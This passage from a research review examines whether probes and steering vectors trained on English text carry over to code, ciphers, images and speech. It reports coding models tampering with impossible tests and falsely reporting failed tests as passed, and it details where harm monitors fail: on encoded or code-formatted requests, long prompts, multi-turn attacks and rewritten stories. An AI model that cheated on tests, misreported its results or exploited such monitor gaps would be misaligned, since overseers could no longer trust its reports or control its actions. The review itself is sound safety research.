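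*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) found that English-centric models pass through English on the way to code, as they do for other human languages. This is harder to interpret for code because it shares many tokens with English. The paper also found that programming languages align closely with one another. How much they share depends on the model. *What, Where, and How* (2026) looked for shared neurons in seven pairs of equivalent Python and Rust constructs. All seven pairs passed its 10% threshold in a DeepSeek model, but only six did in a Qwen model, where function definitions shared 3.8%.

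### Steering coding agents with vectors from stories

The best evidence that a vector can transfer from prose to code concerns reward hacking (here, passing a task's tests without solving the task). In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had three models write 1,774 short stories and dialogues about tasks going well or badly, none of which involved cheating. The difference in mean activations between the two groups of texts gave a "task badness" vector for each model.

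They then subtracted the vector while Qwen3.6-27B worked on a programming task whose tests contradicted each other, so the model could pass them only by tampering with them. Steering strength is a fraction of the activation's length. The last column covers runs in which the model didn't cheat.

| Steering strength | Runs with cheating | Replies to a failed test that noted the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
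| 0 | 97% | – |
| −0.125 | 83% | – |
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At −0.25, the model still identified the tests as impossible but tried honest fixes for longer. At −0.5, it did not cheat, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported failed tests as passed, so this was not an improvement. Standard benchmark scores fell by less than six points, so they would hardly have revealed the problem.

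The effect at −0.25 was fairly specific. A random vector left cheating unchanged, a vector for nostalgia lowered it to 83%, and one for desperation lowered it to 64%. On a second task, adding the task badness vector raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

Results in the other two models were more mixed. Subtracting the vector lowered cheating from 18.7% to 4.0% in gpt-oss-20b and from 42% to 20% in Gemma 4 31B, on different tasks. Adding it did not raise cheating in gpt-oss. In Gemma, neither adding nor subtracting it had an effect on a business task with ambiguous rules about cheating.

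The stories were prose, but many of them were about software work, such as fixing an unreliable test suite. The vector therefore transferred from descriptions of software work to the work itself, a smaller shift than, for example, from cooking to code. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues did not build a vector from coding transcripts, so we cannot tell whether one would have been more effective than the vector built from stories.

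The vector was less useful as a probe. In Qwen, the rise in its score before the first tampering separated 48 cheating runs from 48 others with an AUROC of 0.77. A fixed threshold would have worked badly, because 73% of the honest runs at some point scored as high as the cheating runs did when they cheated. In gpt-oss, the score did not separate cheating from honest failure.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report a similar result for a larger model in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They built vectors for 171 emotions from short stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In coding tasks with impossible requirements, the score for "desperate" rose as attempts failed, according to The Decoder. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

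### Probes for correctness and deception

No published experiment seems to have trained a correctness or deception probe only on prose, applied it to code, and compared it with a probe trained on code. Two recent studies come close in different ways.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts labeled for whether the model knowingly stated something false. Most were chats, but some came from agents using tools. On two benchmarks in which an agent secretly pursues a second task, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that monitored only the agent's actions.

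To use these probes, the researchers insert an English question after each action about whether the agent did anything it was not asked to do, followed by a scripted answer. The probe reads the activations for this English exchange, which depend on the earlier code, rather than the activations for the code itself. Its final score is the score for "No" minus the score for "Yes". The subtraction removes anything the context adds equally to both, including the kind of offset that spoils thresholds in other languages. This may be a better way to monitor code than applying a prose probe to it, though it requires processing a few extra tokens per action.

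Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, trained linear probes to predict whether a program would pass its tests, then tested how well the probes transferred between Python, C++ and Java. Average AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.79 for Qwen3-Coder-30B and from 0.86 to 0.69 for gpt-oss-20b. The probes kept 77% and 54% of their advantage over chance, respectively, although the problems were of the same kind in every language. On gpt-oss, the transferred probe did no better than asking the model whether the program was correct and using the probability of "Yes".

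Much of what transferred was information about problem difficulty. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64 in a new language. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) fits this explanation, because its probe predicted success from the prompt alone. Such a probe can help decide which problems need testing, but it is a poor way to choose between two candidate programs.

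### Harmful requests written as code

In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested a harmfulness classifier that reads activations from Llama 3.3 70B and that, for this test, they trained only on English prose. They rewrote harmful requests and an equal number of harmless texts as three kinds of Python data structure. Accuracy was near 50%, what a classifier would get by giving every input the same label. After further training on fewer than five examples, accuracy rose to nearly 100% for all three formats.

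This quick recovery suggests that the activations still separated harmful from harmless requests and only the boundary was in the wrong place. Moving a boundary takes very little data. If the two classes lie four standard deviations apart along the classifier's direction, and an operator puts the threshold midway between the average of two harmful examples and the average of two harmless ones, expected accuracy is about 96%, compared with 98% for a perfectly placed threshold.

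Finding a new direction is much harder. Llama 3.3 70B's residual stream has 8,192 entries. If the classes form spherical clouds with the same separation, the difference in means from those four examples has a cosine of about 0.04 with the true direction. A probe using that difference in means would have an AUROC of about 0.55.

This argument fails if the classes are much further apart. At a separation of 40 standard deviations, four examples are enough to find a good direction from scratch. The classes here may be far enough apart for this to matter, because the harmful requests came from a set of instructions and the harmless texts from a set of online comments, which differ in much more than harm. Verma and colleagues don't report how well a new classifier trained on only the same few examples performs, or the original classifier's AUROC, which should be high if only the boundary was wrong.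 Either result would distinguish the two explanations.

### Ciphers

The same study tested a classifier on 20 encodings, including base64 and simple letter shifts, eight of which were in its training data. Its average accuracy was 73%, but this is weak evidence that it detects harm. Five of the seven benchmarks contain only harmful prompts, and the other two are about half harmful. A classifier that flagged everything would score about 86%, and one that flagged nothing would score about 14%. Without a separate false-alarm rate for encoded text, the 73% could partly reflect a tendency to flag anything unusual.

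The model itself also seems to have interpreted many of the encodings poorly. Using mismatched pairs as a baseline, Verma and colleagues found that encoded sentences were much less similar to their originals than translations into human languages were.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) show in *Unread or Unenforced?* that a probe can easily appear to work on encoded text. They trained linear probes on plain English in two guard models (language models that label prompts safe or unsafe), then applied the probes to 19 encodings of the same 200 prompts. An ordinary significance test suggested that the probes detected harmful content in 17 encodings for Llama Guard 3 and 12 for WildGuard.

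Most of these results disappeared under stricter tests. Harmful and harmless prompts differed in length, and controlling for this left six encodings for one guard and seven for the other. The researchers then kept only encodings that scored clearly higher than those the guard's base model could not decode at all, which left four for each guard. Testing on prompts that were absent from the probe's training data, even in plain form, removed one more.

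In one of the surviving encodings, which changes the text only superficially, both guards let through some harmful prompts that the probe detected, 8 per 100 prompts for one guard and 7 for the other. Without the last control, the figures would have been 17 and 23. Zhang and colleagues count the result for true ciphers as unmeasured because, although the probe found nothing beyond length, the guards might represent the content in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

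A probe that fails on encoded text can work once the model is taught to decode that text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on five ciphers before and after fine-tuning the model on encoded text. AUROC rose to 0.989 after fine-tuning, with no change to the probes. The probes therefore probably failed earlier because the model decoded the text poorly, rather than because it represented harm separately in encoded text.

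*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) seems to conflict with that result, since its probes had limited success on ciphers when trained only on plain text. Adding one family of ciphers to the training data improved them significantly. The two results may be compatible, because the earlier one is an AUROC and this one is an accuracy, which would fall even if the ciphers only shifted the probes' scores. Reporting both measures on the same model would settle whether they are.

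## Images and sound

Steering vectors built from text often work while a model processes or generates an image. The few tests on sound gave similar results, although some concepts did not transfer. There is far less evidence on probes. Only one published study seems to have trained a harmfulness probe on text and applied it unchanged to requests with images, and the probe's accuracy fell to about chance. No published study seems to have done the same for speech.

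### How images and sound enter a language model

Most models that accept images consist of an ordinary language model, the backbone, with an image encoder attached. The encoder is a separate neural network that divides the image into small squares called patches and computes a vector z for each one. A small projection network P then converts this vector to the size that the backbone uses:

h(0) = P(z)

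In models that accept images, the output of an image encoder becomes image tokens, which sit in the sequence alongside the tokens of the user's question. They pass through the same layers as text, and each layer adds to their residual stream. Models that accept sound work the same way but use an audio encoder, often a version of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper.

Developers train the combined model on images and text, sometimes while keeping the backbone's weights fixed. With fixed weights, the model can answer correctly only if the projection produces vectors that the backbone's layers can already use. A direction that represents "red" in a sentence may therefore also represent it in an image, which is the main reason to expect text vectors to transfer. Transfer may still fail because image tokens can differ from text tokens in directions that the layers ignore, and a probe may depend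 on those directions. If training also changes the backbone, directions from the original text-only model may no longer work.

Other models handle text and images with a single set of weights. They turn an image into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, much like words, and learn to predict the next token, whether text or image. Meta's Chameleon was trained on both kinds of data from the start, so it has no earlier text-only version to take vectors from. For such a model, researchers have to compute text vectors by running text through the multimodal model itself.

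Some recent models, including Google's Gemma 4 12B, have no separate encoder. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) argues that such models learn to do the encoder's work internally. If so, text vectors may transfer worse in the layers that do this work than in later ones.

### Vectors from a text-only backbone

The most direct test of the backbone argument is to take a vector from a text-only model and add it to the image-reading model built on that model. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this with three pairs of models in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*. For example, they added vectors from Gemma 2 2B to PaliGemma 2 3B.

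They started from sentences that each contained a word expressing a concept, such as counting or spatial relations, and made vectors from them in three ways. The first was the difference between the mean activation at those words and the mean activation at the other words in the same sentences. The second was the weights of a linear probe trained to separate the two groups. The third was the average of the features relevant to the concept in a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into features.

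They chose the layer and strength using 500 to 600 questions about images from CV-Bench, and tested on 150 others for each task. The table shows accuracy on spatial relations with the difference in means.

| Model | No steering | Vector added to text tokens | Added to image tokens | Added to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 76.0% | +7.3 | +2.7 | +5.3 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 79.3% | +4.0 | −0.7 | +4.0 |
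| Idefics3 8B | 73.3% | +6.7 | +3.3 | +7.3 |

The largest gains were 7.3 points on spatial relations (11 of 150 questions) and 3.3 points on counting (five questions). The counting gain came from the sparse autoencoder, although the abstract attributes both gains to the difference in means, which added at most 2.7 points on counting. A few combinations lowered accuracy by up to 2 points.

Most of the improvement came from steering the words of the question. Averaged over the three models, steering with the difference in means added 6.0 points at the text tokens and 1.8 at the image tokens. The results therefore show that text vectors still work after a language model is trained to read images, but they are weaker evidence that the model uses the same directions for image tokens.

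Gan and colleagues tested image tokens more directly in a small demonstration on colour. They gave PaliGemma 2 10B a plain yellow-orange image and added a "red" feature from the text-only model to the image tokens at layer 20. As they increased the feature's strength, the model's most likely answer moved from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. If the feature merely promoted the word "red", the answer would have been less likely to pass through orange.

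With the same layer and strength, the difference in means also raised accuracy on five other datasets by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.0 for the prompt that had worked best on CV-Bench. A good part of this gain came from CLEVR, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, where Idefics3's counting accuracy rose from 59.8% to 94.0%. The unsteered model had scored higher, at 66.5%, on a harder version of the same task, so something other than counting ability, perhaps the form of the answer, may have lowered its score on CLEVR.

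The steering vectors were tuned by choosing among 16 layers and six strengths, so a random vector tuned in the same way would have been a useful control. In Kirtane and Huang's tests, such a vector produced more than a quarter of the native gain. The vector for object attributes also improved answers about spatial relations, so part of the effect may not be specific to the concept.

### Emotion vectors with a cosine of 0.24

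Emotion vectors give much clearer evidence about image tokens. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) built vectors for six emotions from short stories, following the method Sofroniew and colleagues used on Claude. They built a second set from photographs of faces. For each set, they averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all six, removed directions that varied a lot in neutral material and scaled the result to length 1.

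They then scaled one vector to half the average length of an activation and added it to every image token while the model processed a new face. The table shows how much this raised the log-probability of the matching emotion in Qwen3-VL 8B.

| Face dataset | Cosine of text and image vectors | Text vector | Image vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | 0.24 | +6.07 | +5.34 | +0.25 |
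| AffectNet | 0.25 | +4.77 | +4.96 | +0.19 |

An increase of 6.07 multiplies a probability by about 430, and one of 4.77 by about 120. Such increases do not always change the answer, because the test used faces that the model had classified correctly, so most of the added emotions started out very unlikely. In a separate check on RAF-DB, steering changed the predicted emotion for 47% of the images and the predicted gender for 2%. Text vectors also worked about as well as image vectors in InternVL3.5 8B and Ministral 3 8B, though both had smaller effects there.

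The text vectors had 114% of the image vectors' effect on RAF-DB and 96% on AffectNet, even though their cosine similarity with the image vectors was only about 0.25. The effect of an imported vector was therefore not proportional to its cosine with the native one.

A simple model can account for this. Suppose that later layers respond only to one direction, g, and that each vector is partly g and partly something that those layers ignore. In three dimensions:

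- g = (1, 0, 0)
- text vector = (0.49, 0.87, 0)
- image vector = (0.49, 0, 0.87)

The two vectors have a cosine of 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24, but they steer equally well because each contains the same amount of g. The ignored part of the text vector might reflect the style of stories, while the ignored part of the image vector might reflect the look of a face. Two estimated vectors can therefore have a low cosine because both are noisy, even if the model represents the concept the same way in text and images.

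Another experiment by Xing and colleagues supports this account. They built a small set of directions shared by three models and by seven sources of stories and images, and split each of Qwen3-VL's emotion vectors into the part along these directions and the remainder. The shared part steered slightly better than the whole vector, and the remainder did very little. The account also predicts that averaging the text and image vectors, then rescaling the average to length 1, would raise the effect by about 27%, because the ignored parts would partly cancel. Averaging helped in the same way when Liu and colleagues combined vectors for figurative language from several languages.

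A more complex measure of similarity did no better than cosine at predicting which dataset would favour text vectors. Xing and colleagues rotated the text vectors to match the image vectors for five emotions, then checked how well the same rotation aligned the sixth. For the stories used in the steering test, the resulting cosine was 0.43 with AffectNet and 0.20 with RAF-DB, but RAF-DB was the dataset where the text vectors outperformed the image vectors. The RAF-DB image vectors may have been worse, as the images that scored highest on the RAF-DB "disgust" vector in Qwen3-VL were mostly happy or neutral faces.

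### Moving vectors between writing and drawing

Researchers can test transfer in both directions with models that generate both text and images. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) used three such models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, each of which generates both with the same weights.

The text vectors came from 100 pairs of sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". For the image vectors, an image editor produced two versions of the same picture, for example one with a happy face and one with a sad face. Each vector was then added while the model was writing or drawing something neutral. A judge model compared the steered output with an unsteered one and picked the one that showed more of the concept.

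The paper's main measure, recovery, is the transferred vector's success rate, averaged over a range of strengths, divided by the same average for the native vector. The table shows recovery averaged over the three models and over early, middle and late layers.

| Concept | Text vector, drawing | Image vector, writing |
|---|---|---|
| Sad or happy | 95% | 95% |
| Young or old | 145% | 60% |
| Clean or dirty | 97% | 69% |
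| Peaceful or chaotic | 106% | 70% |
| Small or large | 112% | 32% |
| Far or near | 93% | 82% |
| Left or right | 8% | 1% |
| Blue or red | 97% | 88% |
| Average | 104% | 68% |

Values above 100% mostly reflect weak native vectors. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, image vectors steered image generation only about half as well as they did in UniAR, which raises the relative scores of the text vectors. UniAR therefore gives the fairest comparison. In its middle layers, transferred vectors recovered 84% of the native effect on images and 74% on text.

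Zeng and colleagues tested each vector over its own usable range of strengths, and transferred vectors needed larger strengths, so the 84% figure does not describe how well they work at equal strength. Reusing a strength chosen for text on images could therefore produce a much smaller effect. The emotion study, by contrast, found nearly equal effects at equal strength, so the size of the adjustment has to be determined by testing the model in question.

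Left–right vectors failed to transfer in almost every case, but even the native vectors had only moderate success with drawing in UniAR and little effect elsewhere, so there was hardly anything to transfer. This is consistent with the gains on spatial questions that Gan and colleagues found. Their vector came from spatial words in general and may have made the model attend more to spatial relations, whereas a left–right vector has to move an object to a particular side. The failure with size is more informative. The text vector changed the size of drawn objects, but the image vector had little effect on writing.

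Vectors for concepts that belong to only one modality had odd effects in the other. In UniAR, a vector for formal rather than colloquial English made people in the images dress more formally. A vector for French rather than English added mansard roofs and old cars, and also made people look more feminine, which nobody had intended. A vector for low image resolution made the model write shorter texts that expressed more uncertainty. An operator who checked a vector only on text would miss such side effects in images.

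Cosine similarity predicted transfer only loosely. Its rank correlation with recovery was 0.38 over all models, concepts and layers, and reached 0.76 for text vectors applied to images in UniAR. In Emu3.5, the text and image vectors had a cosine near zero for every concept except colour, yet the text vectors steered image generation slightly better than the native image vectors, which were weak. A cosine near zero is therefore a reason to doubt transfer, as it was between languages, but does not rule it out.

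Text and image activations also lay far apart. In UniAR's middle layers, the average activations for happy images and happy sentences were over ten times as far apart as those for happy and sad images. The direction from sad to happy was still similar in the two modalities, with a cosine of 0.47. Activations for different languages also share directions but lie in different regions, which is why thresholds fail across languages. The gap between text and images looks much larger.

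Shared weights may contribute to these results. Zeng and colleagues contrast their results with those of an earlier study by Wang and Li (2026), which found that text vectors transferred well to images but image vectors transferred poorly to text. That study mainly used a model with separate weights for generating text and images, and it tested short answers to questions rather than free writing.

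### Colour patches and animal sounds

Wu and colleagues, who proposed the semantic hub hypothesis, tested whether vectors for English words can replace a model's activations for images or sound. They gave Chameleon an image with two colours and replaced the activations for one of them with the output vector for the name of a third colour. They did this at every layer from a chosen one onward, then asked which two colours were in the image. A run succeeded only if the model named both the new colour and the original colour that was left unchanged. At the best starting layer, it did so in over 80% of 48 cases.

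The untouched colour is a good control, because an intervention that just made the model output "green" could have changed both answers. But replacing an activation removes everything the image had put there, so the result shows that later layers can use a word's vector at an image position, not that the image had represented its own colour along that direction. When Wu and colleagues applied the logit lens to plain colour patches in LLaVA, a model with an attached encoder, the nearest word was the right colour at most a little over 20% of the time.

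The sound experiment used SALMONN, which combines a language model with audio encoders. The model received 1,000 recordings of animals, each with the question "Is this animal a mammal?" The intervention at layer 13 added the output vector for a different animal's name minus the one for the animal in the recording. For a dog's bark, this could be "duck" minus "dog". As the strength of the intervention increased, the model became less likely to answer "yes" for mammals and more likely to answer "yes" for non-mammals.

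The answer was "yes" or "no" rather than the name of an animal, so the model had to use the added information. But adding "duck" might have been enough without subtracting "dog". If the subtraction made no difference, the experiment would show that SALMONN can answer questions about an inserted word, but not that it represents a bark along the same direction as the word "dog". Wu and colleagues do not report a comparison with adding "duck" alone or with a random vector.

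Other measurements by the same researchers suggest that models represent images and sounds somewhat like their descriptions. In LLaVA and Chameleon, activations for images were more similar to those for their own captions than to those for other captions, and SALMONN showed the same pattern for sounds and their labels. As with translations, similarity between whole activations doesn't show whether a property that accounts for little of the activation, such as harmfulness, has the same direction in both modalities.

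### Steering for safety

Refusal seems to transfer well from text to speech in at least one model. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, found that a refusal direction fitted on text had 99% of the effect on spoken requests that a direction fitted on speech had. For transfer from speech to text, the figure was 73%. The two directions had a cosine of 0.76. The effect is the change in the model's tendency to refuse, measured at the first word of its answer, and this does not always match what the model goes on to write.

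The requests were written prompts read word for word by a synthetic voice. A model that internally converts such speech to text could reuse its text direction without representing harm in the sound itself. This may be enough for a safety tool when the harm is in the words, but it would not help when the harm depends on tone of voice or background noise, which the experiment did not cover.

Steering towards refusal can also make a model refuse harmless spoken requests, as it did with harmless requests in low-resource languages. *SARSteer* (2025) takes its vector from the change in a model's activations when a written refusal such as "I cannot assist with that" accompanies a harmful spoken request. This is only partly a text vector, since the model is also processing the audio. To reduce refusals of harmless requests, the method removes the part of the vector that overlaps with the main directions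 of those requests.

Some papers report that the mechanisms a model uses for text do not activate for images. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) compared pairs of harmless requests with pairs in which one request was harmful. In Llama 3.2 11B Vision, layers 9 to 20 separated harmful from harmless text but showed no clear separation when the harm was in an image. If these activations do not encode harm in images, no text probe could find it there. But comparisons of whole activations can miss a property that occupies a single direction, as the silhouette scores for refusal did. A native probe trained on image requests at the same layers would settle whether the activations encode harm.

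In *Internal Activation Revision*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) steered three image-reading models towards safer answers and compared vectors made from text with vectors made from requests that included images. Text vectors were usable, but the best version used images. That version lowered the success rate of attacks by an average of 34 to 53 points on four benchmarks. It also lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on a set of science questions and by 1.2 points on general questions about images.

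### Text-trained probes on images and speech

Li and colleagues also ran what seems to be the only published zero-shot test of a text-trained probe on images, leaving aside OmniGuard's image and audio classifiers. They trained probes on LLaVA 1.5 7B to distinguish safe written instructions from unsafe ones. Each probe was a small neural network with two hidden layers, so it was not linear, and it was trained on the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) rather than on the residual stream.

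About 85% of the heads were still above 80% accuracy on a second set of written instructions, but nearly all fell to about chance on instructions that came with images. Training on the second text set and testing on the first gave much the same result, so the failure is not specific to one training set.

This is a poor result for anyone hoping to reuse a text monitor, but the probes may still rank unsafe requests above safe ones. Suppose the offset between text and image requests is five times as long as the gap between safe and unsafe requests. If the offset has a cosine of 0.2 with the probe's direction, every score moves by 5 × 0.2 = 1 gap. With its threshold halfway between the classes, the probe would then give nearly all image requests the same label, so its accuracy on a balanced test would be about 50% even if its AUROC were close to 1. A large offset is plausible because, in plots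 of LLaVA's activations, the two text sets overlapped and the image set lay far from both. Verma and colleagues saw the same drop to about 50% on requests written as code, and they fixed it with a handful of examples.

The image set makes the accuracy even harder to interpret. Half of it is harmful requests from the SafeBench benchmark, and the other half comes from two subsets of the VLGuard benchmark that both contain unsafe requests. If the researchers counted the VLGuard half as safe, a perfect detector of harm would score 50%. If they counted it as unsafe, the set has no harmless requests, and accuracy is only the share of requests that the probe flagged.

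Studies that look similar do not fill the gap:

- Foo and Lee report an AUROC of at least 0.997 for harmful speech, but with directions fitted on speech.
- Xing and colleagues used their image vectors to classify faces, and with Qwen3-VL on AffectNet these did slightly better than asking the model (51.4% against 47.6%). They did not classify faces with the text vectors.
- *Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026) found that the logit lens recovered facts equally well from text, from images and from intelligible synthetic speech. The logit lens is a fixed readout of words rather than a trained probe, and the speech test had only 24 facts.
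- *SEA-Guard* (2026) is a safety classifier for Southeast Asian languages and cultures that learned from text alone, yet it beat competing models on most tests with images. It is a whole fine-tuned language model, so all its layers could adapt to the task. Its success suggests that text training can teach a model something about harm in images, but not that a single direction carries it.

The successful steering experiments cannot substitute for tests of probes either, because vectors that steer equally well can still transfer badly as probes. In the three-dimensional example above, the text and image vectors steered equally well because only g affected later layers, but a probe does not filter out the rest. If happy and sad images differ along the image vector, a probe that uses the text vector could lose about half of its advantage over chance, as in the earlier calculation for spherical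 clouds with the same cosine.

A better test would need little new data. Researchers could pair harmful and harmless requests that use similar images, train linear probes on text at several layers, and compare their AUROC on the image requests with that of native probes, which are trained on image requests. Subtracting the average activation of ordinary image requests would show how much of any failure comes from an offset between text and image activations. For speech, the same test should include recordings in which the words are harmless but the tone or background sounds are not, because reading prompts aloud mostly tests whether the model can transcribe them.

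## What monitors built from English text can be relied on to do

A monitor trained only on English text can usually rank blatantly harmful requests above ordinary ones in languages with plenty of training data. It cannot be relied on to work in low-resource languages, on code or images, or with a threshold set on English text. Some of these failures are easy to fix, but operators have to test each language to find them.

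### The argument for a single English monitor

The case for covering every input with an English monitor rests on four premises:

1. The model represents the property, such as harmfulness, in one shared place for every kind of input.
2. The tool trained on English reads that place.
3. A threshold set on English is right for every other input.
4. Users never send an input that the model represents somewhere else.

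If all four hold, the monitor covers everything.

There is good evidence that languages share internal representations of simple concepts when the languages are major ones, but researchers still disagree about whether this extends to harmfulness in low-resource languages. The best evidence that it does comes from Aziz and colleagues, whose direction, derived from ten high-resource languages, ranked harmful requests well even in languages where the models rarely refused. They also tested their classifiers on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts in Indonesian and three related languages that native speakers wrote or edited, which includes local risks such as regional separatism. With one harmful and one harmless example per language to set the threshold, and with harmful and harmless prompts weighted equally, the best classifiers averaged 90% accuracy on Gemma 2 9B and 89% on Qwen2.5 7B, but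 only 71% on Llama 3.1 8B.

The harmless prompts in that test were ordinary instructions, so the classifiers may have detected harmfulness or something that goes with it, such as topic or wording. To distinguish these, Balani and Panda (2026) trained two English probes on Qwen2.5 7B in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. They trained one to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions and the other on XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones in wording. They applied both probes to machine translations in nine languages. The table gives the AUROC for English and seven of those languages.

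| Language | Ordinary harmless prompts | Look-alike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Chinese | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The results on Aya Expanse 8B were similar. A monitor that scores nearly perfectly in Amharic on the usual test can therefore perform close to chance when harmless requests sound dangerous.

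Balani and Panda conclude that the model's representation of harm itself gets worse in low-resource languages. This may be true, but they trained no native probes, so the model could instead represent harm in a different direction in Amharic. They also chose each probe's layer on English data, which put the look-alike probe at layer 23 of 28 and the other at layer 13, and transfer tends to be worse in late layers. Translation could also be a cause, since "kill a Python process" may not sound harmless in Telugu. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar translation-quality scores but very different losses (0.21, 0.04 and 0.02), although those scores measure character overlap and could miss a lost double meaning. The test prompts were translations of the probe's own training prompts, which probably made transfer look better than it is.

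An English probe may be reliable if it is trained on look-alike prompts from the start. The probe trained that way scored at least 0.93 in all six high- and medium-resource languages.

The claim that one threshold works for every language has the least support, because scores often shift between languages even when the ranking stays the same. The usual response is that a little labeled data can correct this. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two labeled examples per class often improved classification, and that examples from one low-resource language could help in others. On Gemma, the average F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.912 in the language that supplied the examples and 0.908 in other low-resource languages. On Llama, it fell from 0.804 to 0.628. A monitor corrected this way is no longer built from English alone, and an operator would still have to test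 how well the correction transfers between languages on their own model.

The last premise fails for inputs that people send every day. Probes trained on text fell to about chance on requests with images, and an English-trained classifier did the same on requests written as code. A monitor's failure on an input matters less if the model cannot understand the input either, because the model then cannot give much help with it. This argument holds fairly well for ciphers, where probes improved once researchers taught the model to decode the text, but not for images, which these models understand well enough to discuss.

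### OmniGuard

OmniGuard is the most direct attempt to build a monitor on shared representations. Verma and colleagues look for the layer where a model's representations of translations are most similar, then train a small neural network on that layer's representations to detect harmful prompts.

To choose the layer, they average each sentence's activations over its tokens and compute a "universality score", or U-Score. With English sentences e₁ to e_N and their translations t₁ to t_N, it is

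U-Score = average of cos(eᵢ, tᵢ) − average of cos(eᵢ, tⱼ) over all i ≠ j

If translations had an average cosine of 0.90 and mismatched sentences 0.75, the U-Score would be 0.15.

In Llama 3.3 70B, the average U-Score over natural languages peaked at layer 57 of 81. A classifier trained at that layer averaged 73.4% accuracy on four toxicity benchmarks, compared with 64.4% at layer 10, 68.3% at layer 75 and 59.1% at the last layer. But Verma and colleagues compared only these four layers, so an ordinary search on validation data might have found a layer that was as good or better. The U-Score also compares whole sentences, and it can be high at a layer where different languages represent harmfulness along different directions.

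The classifier was trained on 2,800 English prompts, half of them harmful, and their translations. The training data covered 29 natural languages and eight ciphers, about half of the 73 "languages" in the study. Its accuracy was 86% over all 53 natural languages and 82% on languages missing from the training data. Accuracy differed unusually little between high-resource languages (88%) and low-resource ones (86%). PolyGuard, a guard model trained on 17 languages, scored 94% in high-resource languages and 79% in low-resource ones.

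The average for unseen languages covers 36 "languages", 12 of which are ciphers that probably lower it. On the other hand, many of the 24 natural languages have a close relative in the training data. For example, the classifier trained on Bosnian, which is close to Croatian and Serbian, and on Swedish, which is close to Danish and Norwegian. Separate results for Basque, Armenian and Amharic, which have no such relative in the training data, would be more informative.

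False alarms are a bigger concern. Five of the benchmarks contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the share of harmful prompts caught, which averaged 86% in unseen languages. The other two contain roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, and accuracy on them was about 72%. With equal numbers, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to twice the 28% error rate, or about 56 percentage points. If the classifier missed 14% of the harmful texts, as it did on the other five benchmarks, it flagged about 42% of the harmless ones. The false-alarm rate on real traffic is unknown and could be much lower, because these two benchmarks consist of online comments rather than requests to a chatbot.

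None of these results show transfer from English alone. OmniGuard was tested with an English-only classifier only on code, and it failed that test. When Aziz and colleagues retrained OmniGuard on ten high-resource languages, adding examples from each low-resource target language improved it. Their simpler linear classifiers did about as well or better with the same data.

For images and speech, Verma and colleagues built separate classifiers in separate models:

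| Input | Model and layer | Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Molmo 7B, layer 22 of 28 | About 3,500 pairs of images and questions | 88% |
| Speech | LLaMA-Omni 8B, layer 21 of 32 | The English prompts, read by a synthetic voice | 93% |

Each classifier was trained on the same kind of input it was tested on, so the results show that these layers contain information about harm, but they don't show that a classifier trained on text could find it in an image or a recording.

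The image benchmarks consist largely or entirely of attacks, so the 88% result is weak evidence about false alarms. All the harmless training images came from one general-purpose benchmark, and the classifier may partly have learned to recognise that benchmark. The speech classifier did worst on the one speech benchmark that clearly includes harmless examples. Its accuracy there was 82%, compared with 93% for OmniGuard on the same material as English text.

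### Probes in commercial use

A probe can easily fail when the input changes, even if the language stays the same. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, mostly using short prompts. A simple linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts. A better design, still trained without any long prompts, missed 3% of the attacks in very long prompts. However, this probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

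Kramár and colleagues break their results down by prompt length, number of turns and type of attack, but not by language, so the paper doesn't show how well these probes work outside English. The probe's design solved the problem with prompt length, but for most other changes in the input they also recommend more varied training data, so design alone may not be enough for other languages.

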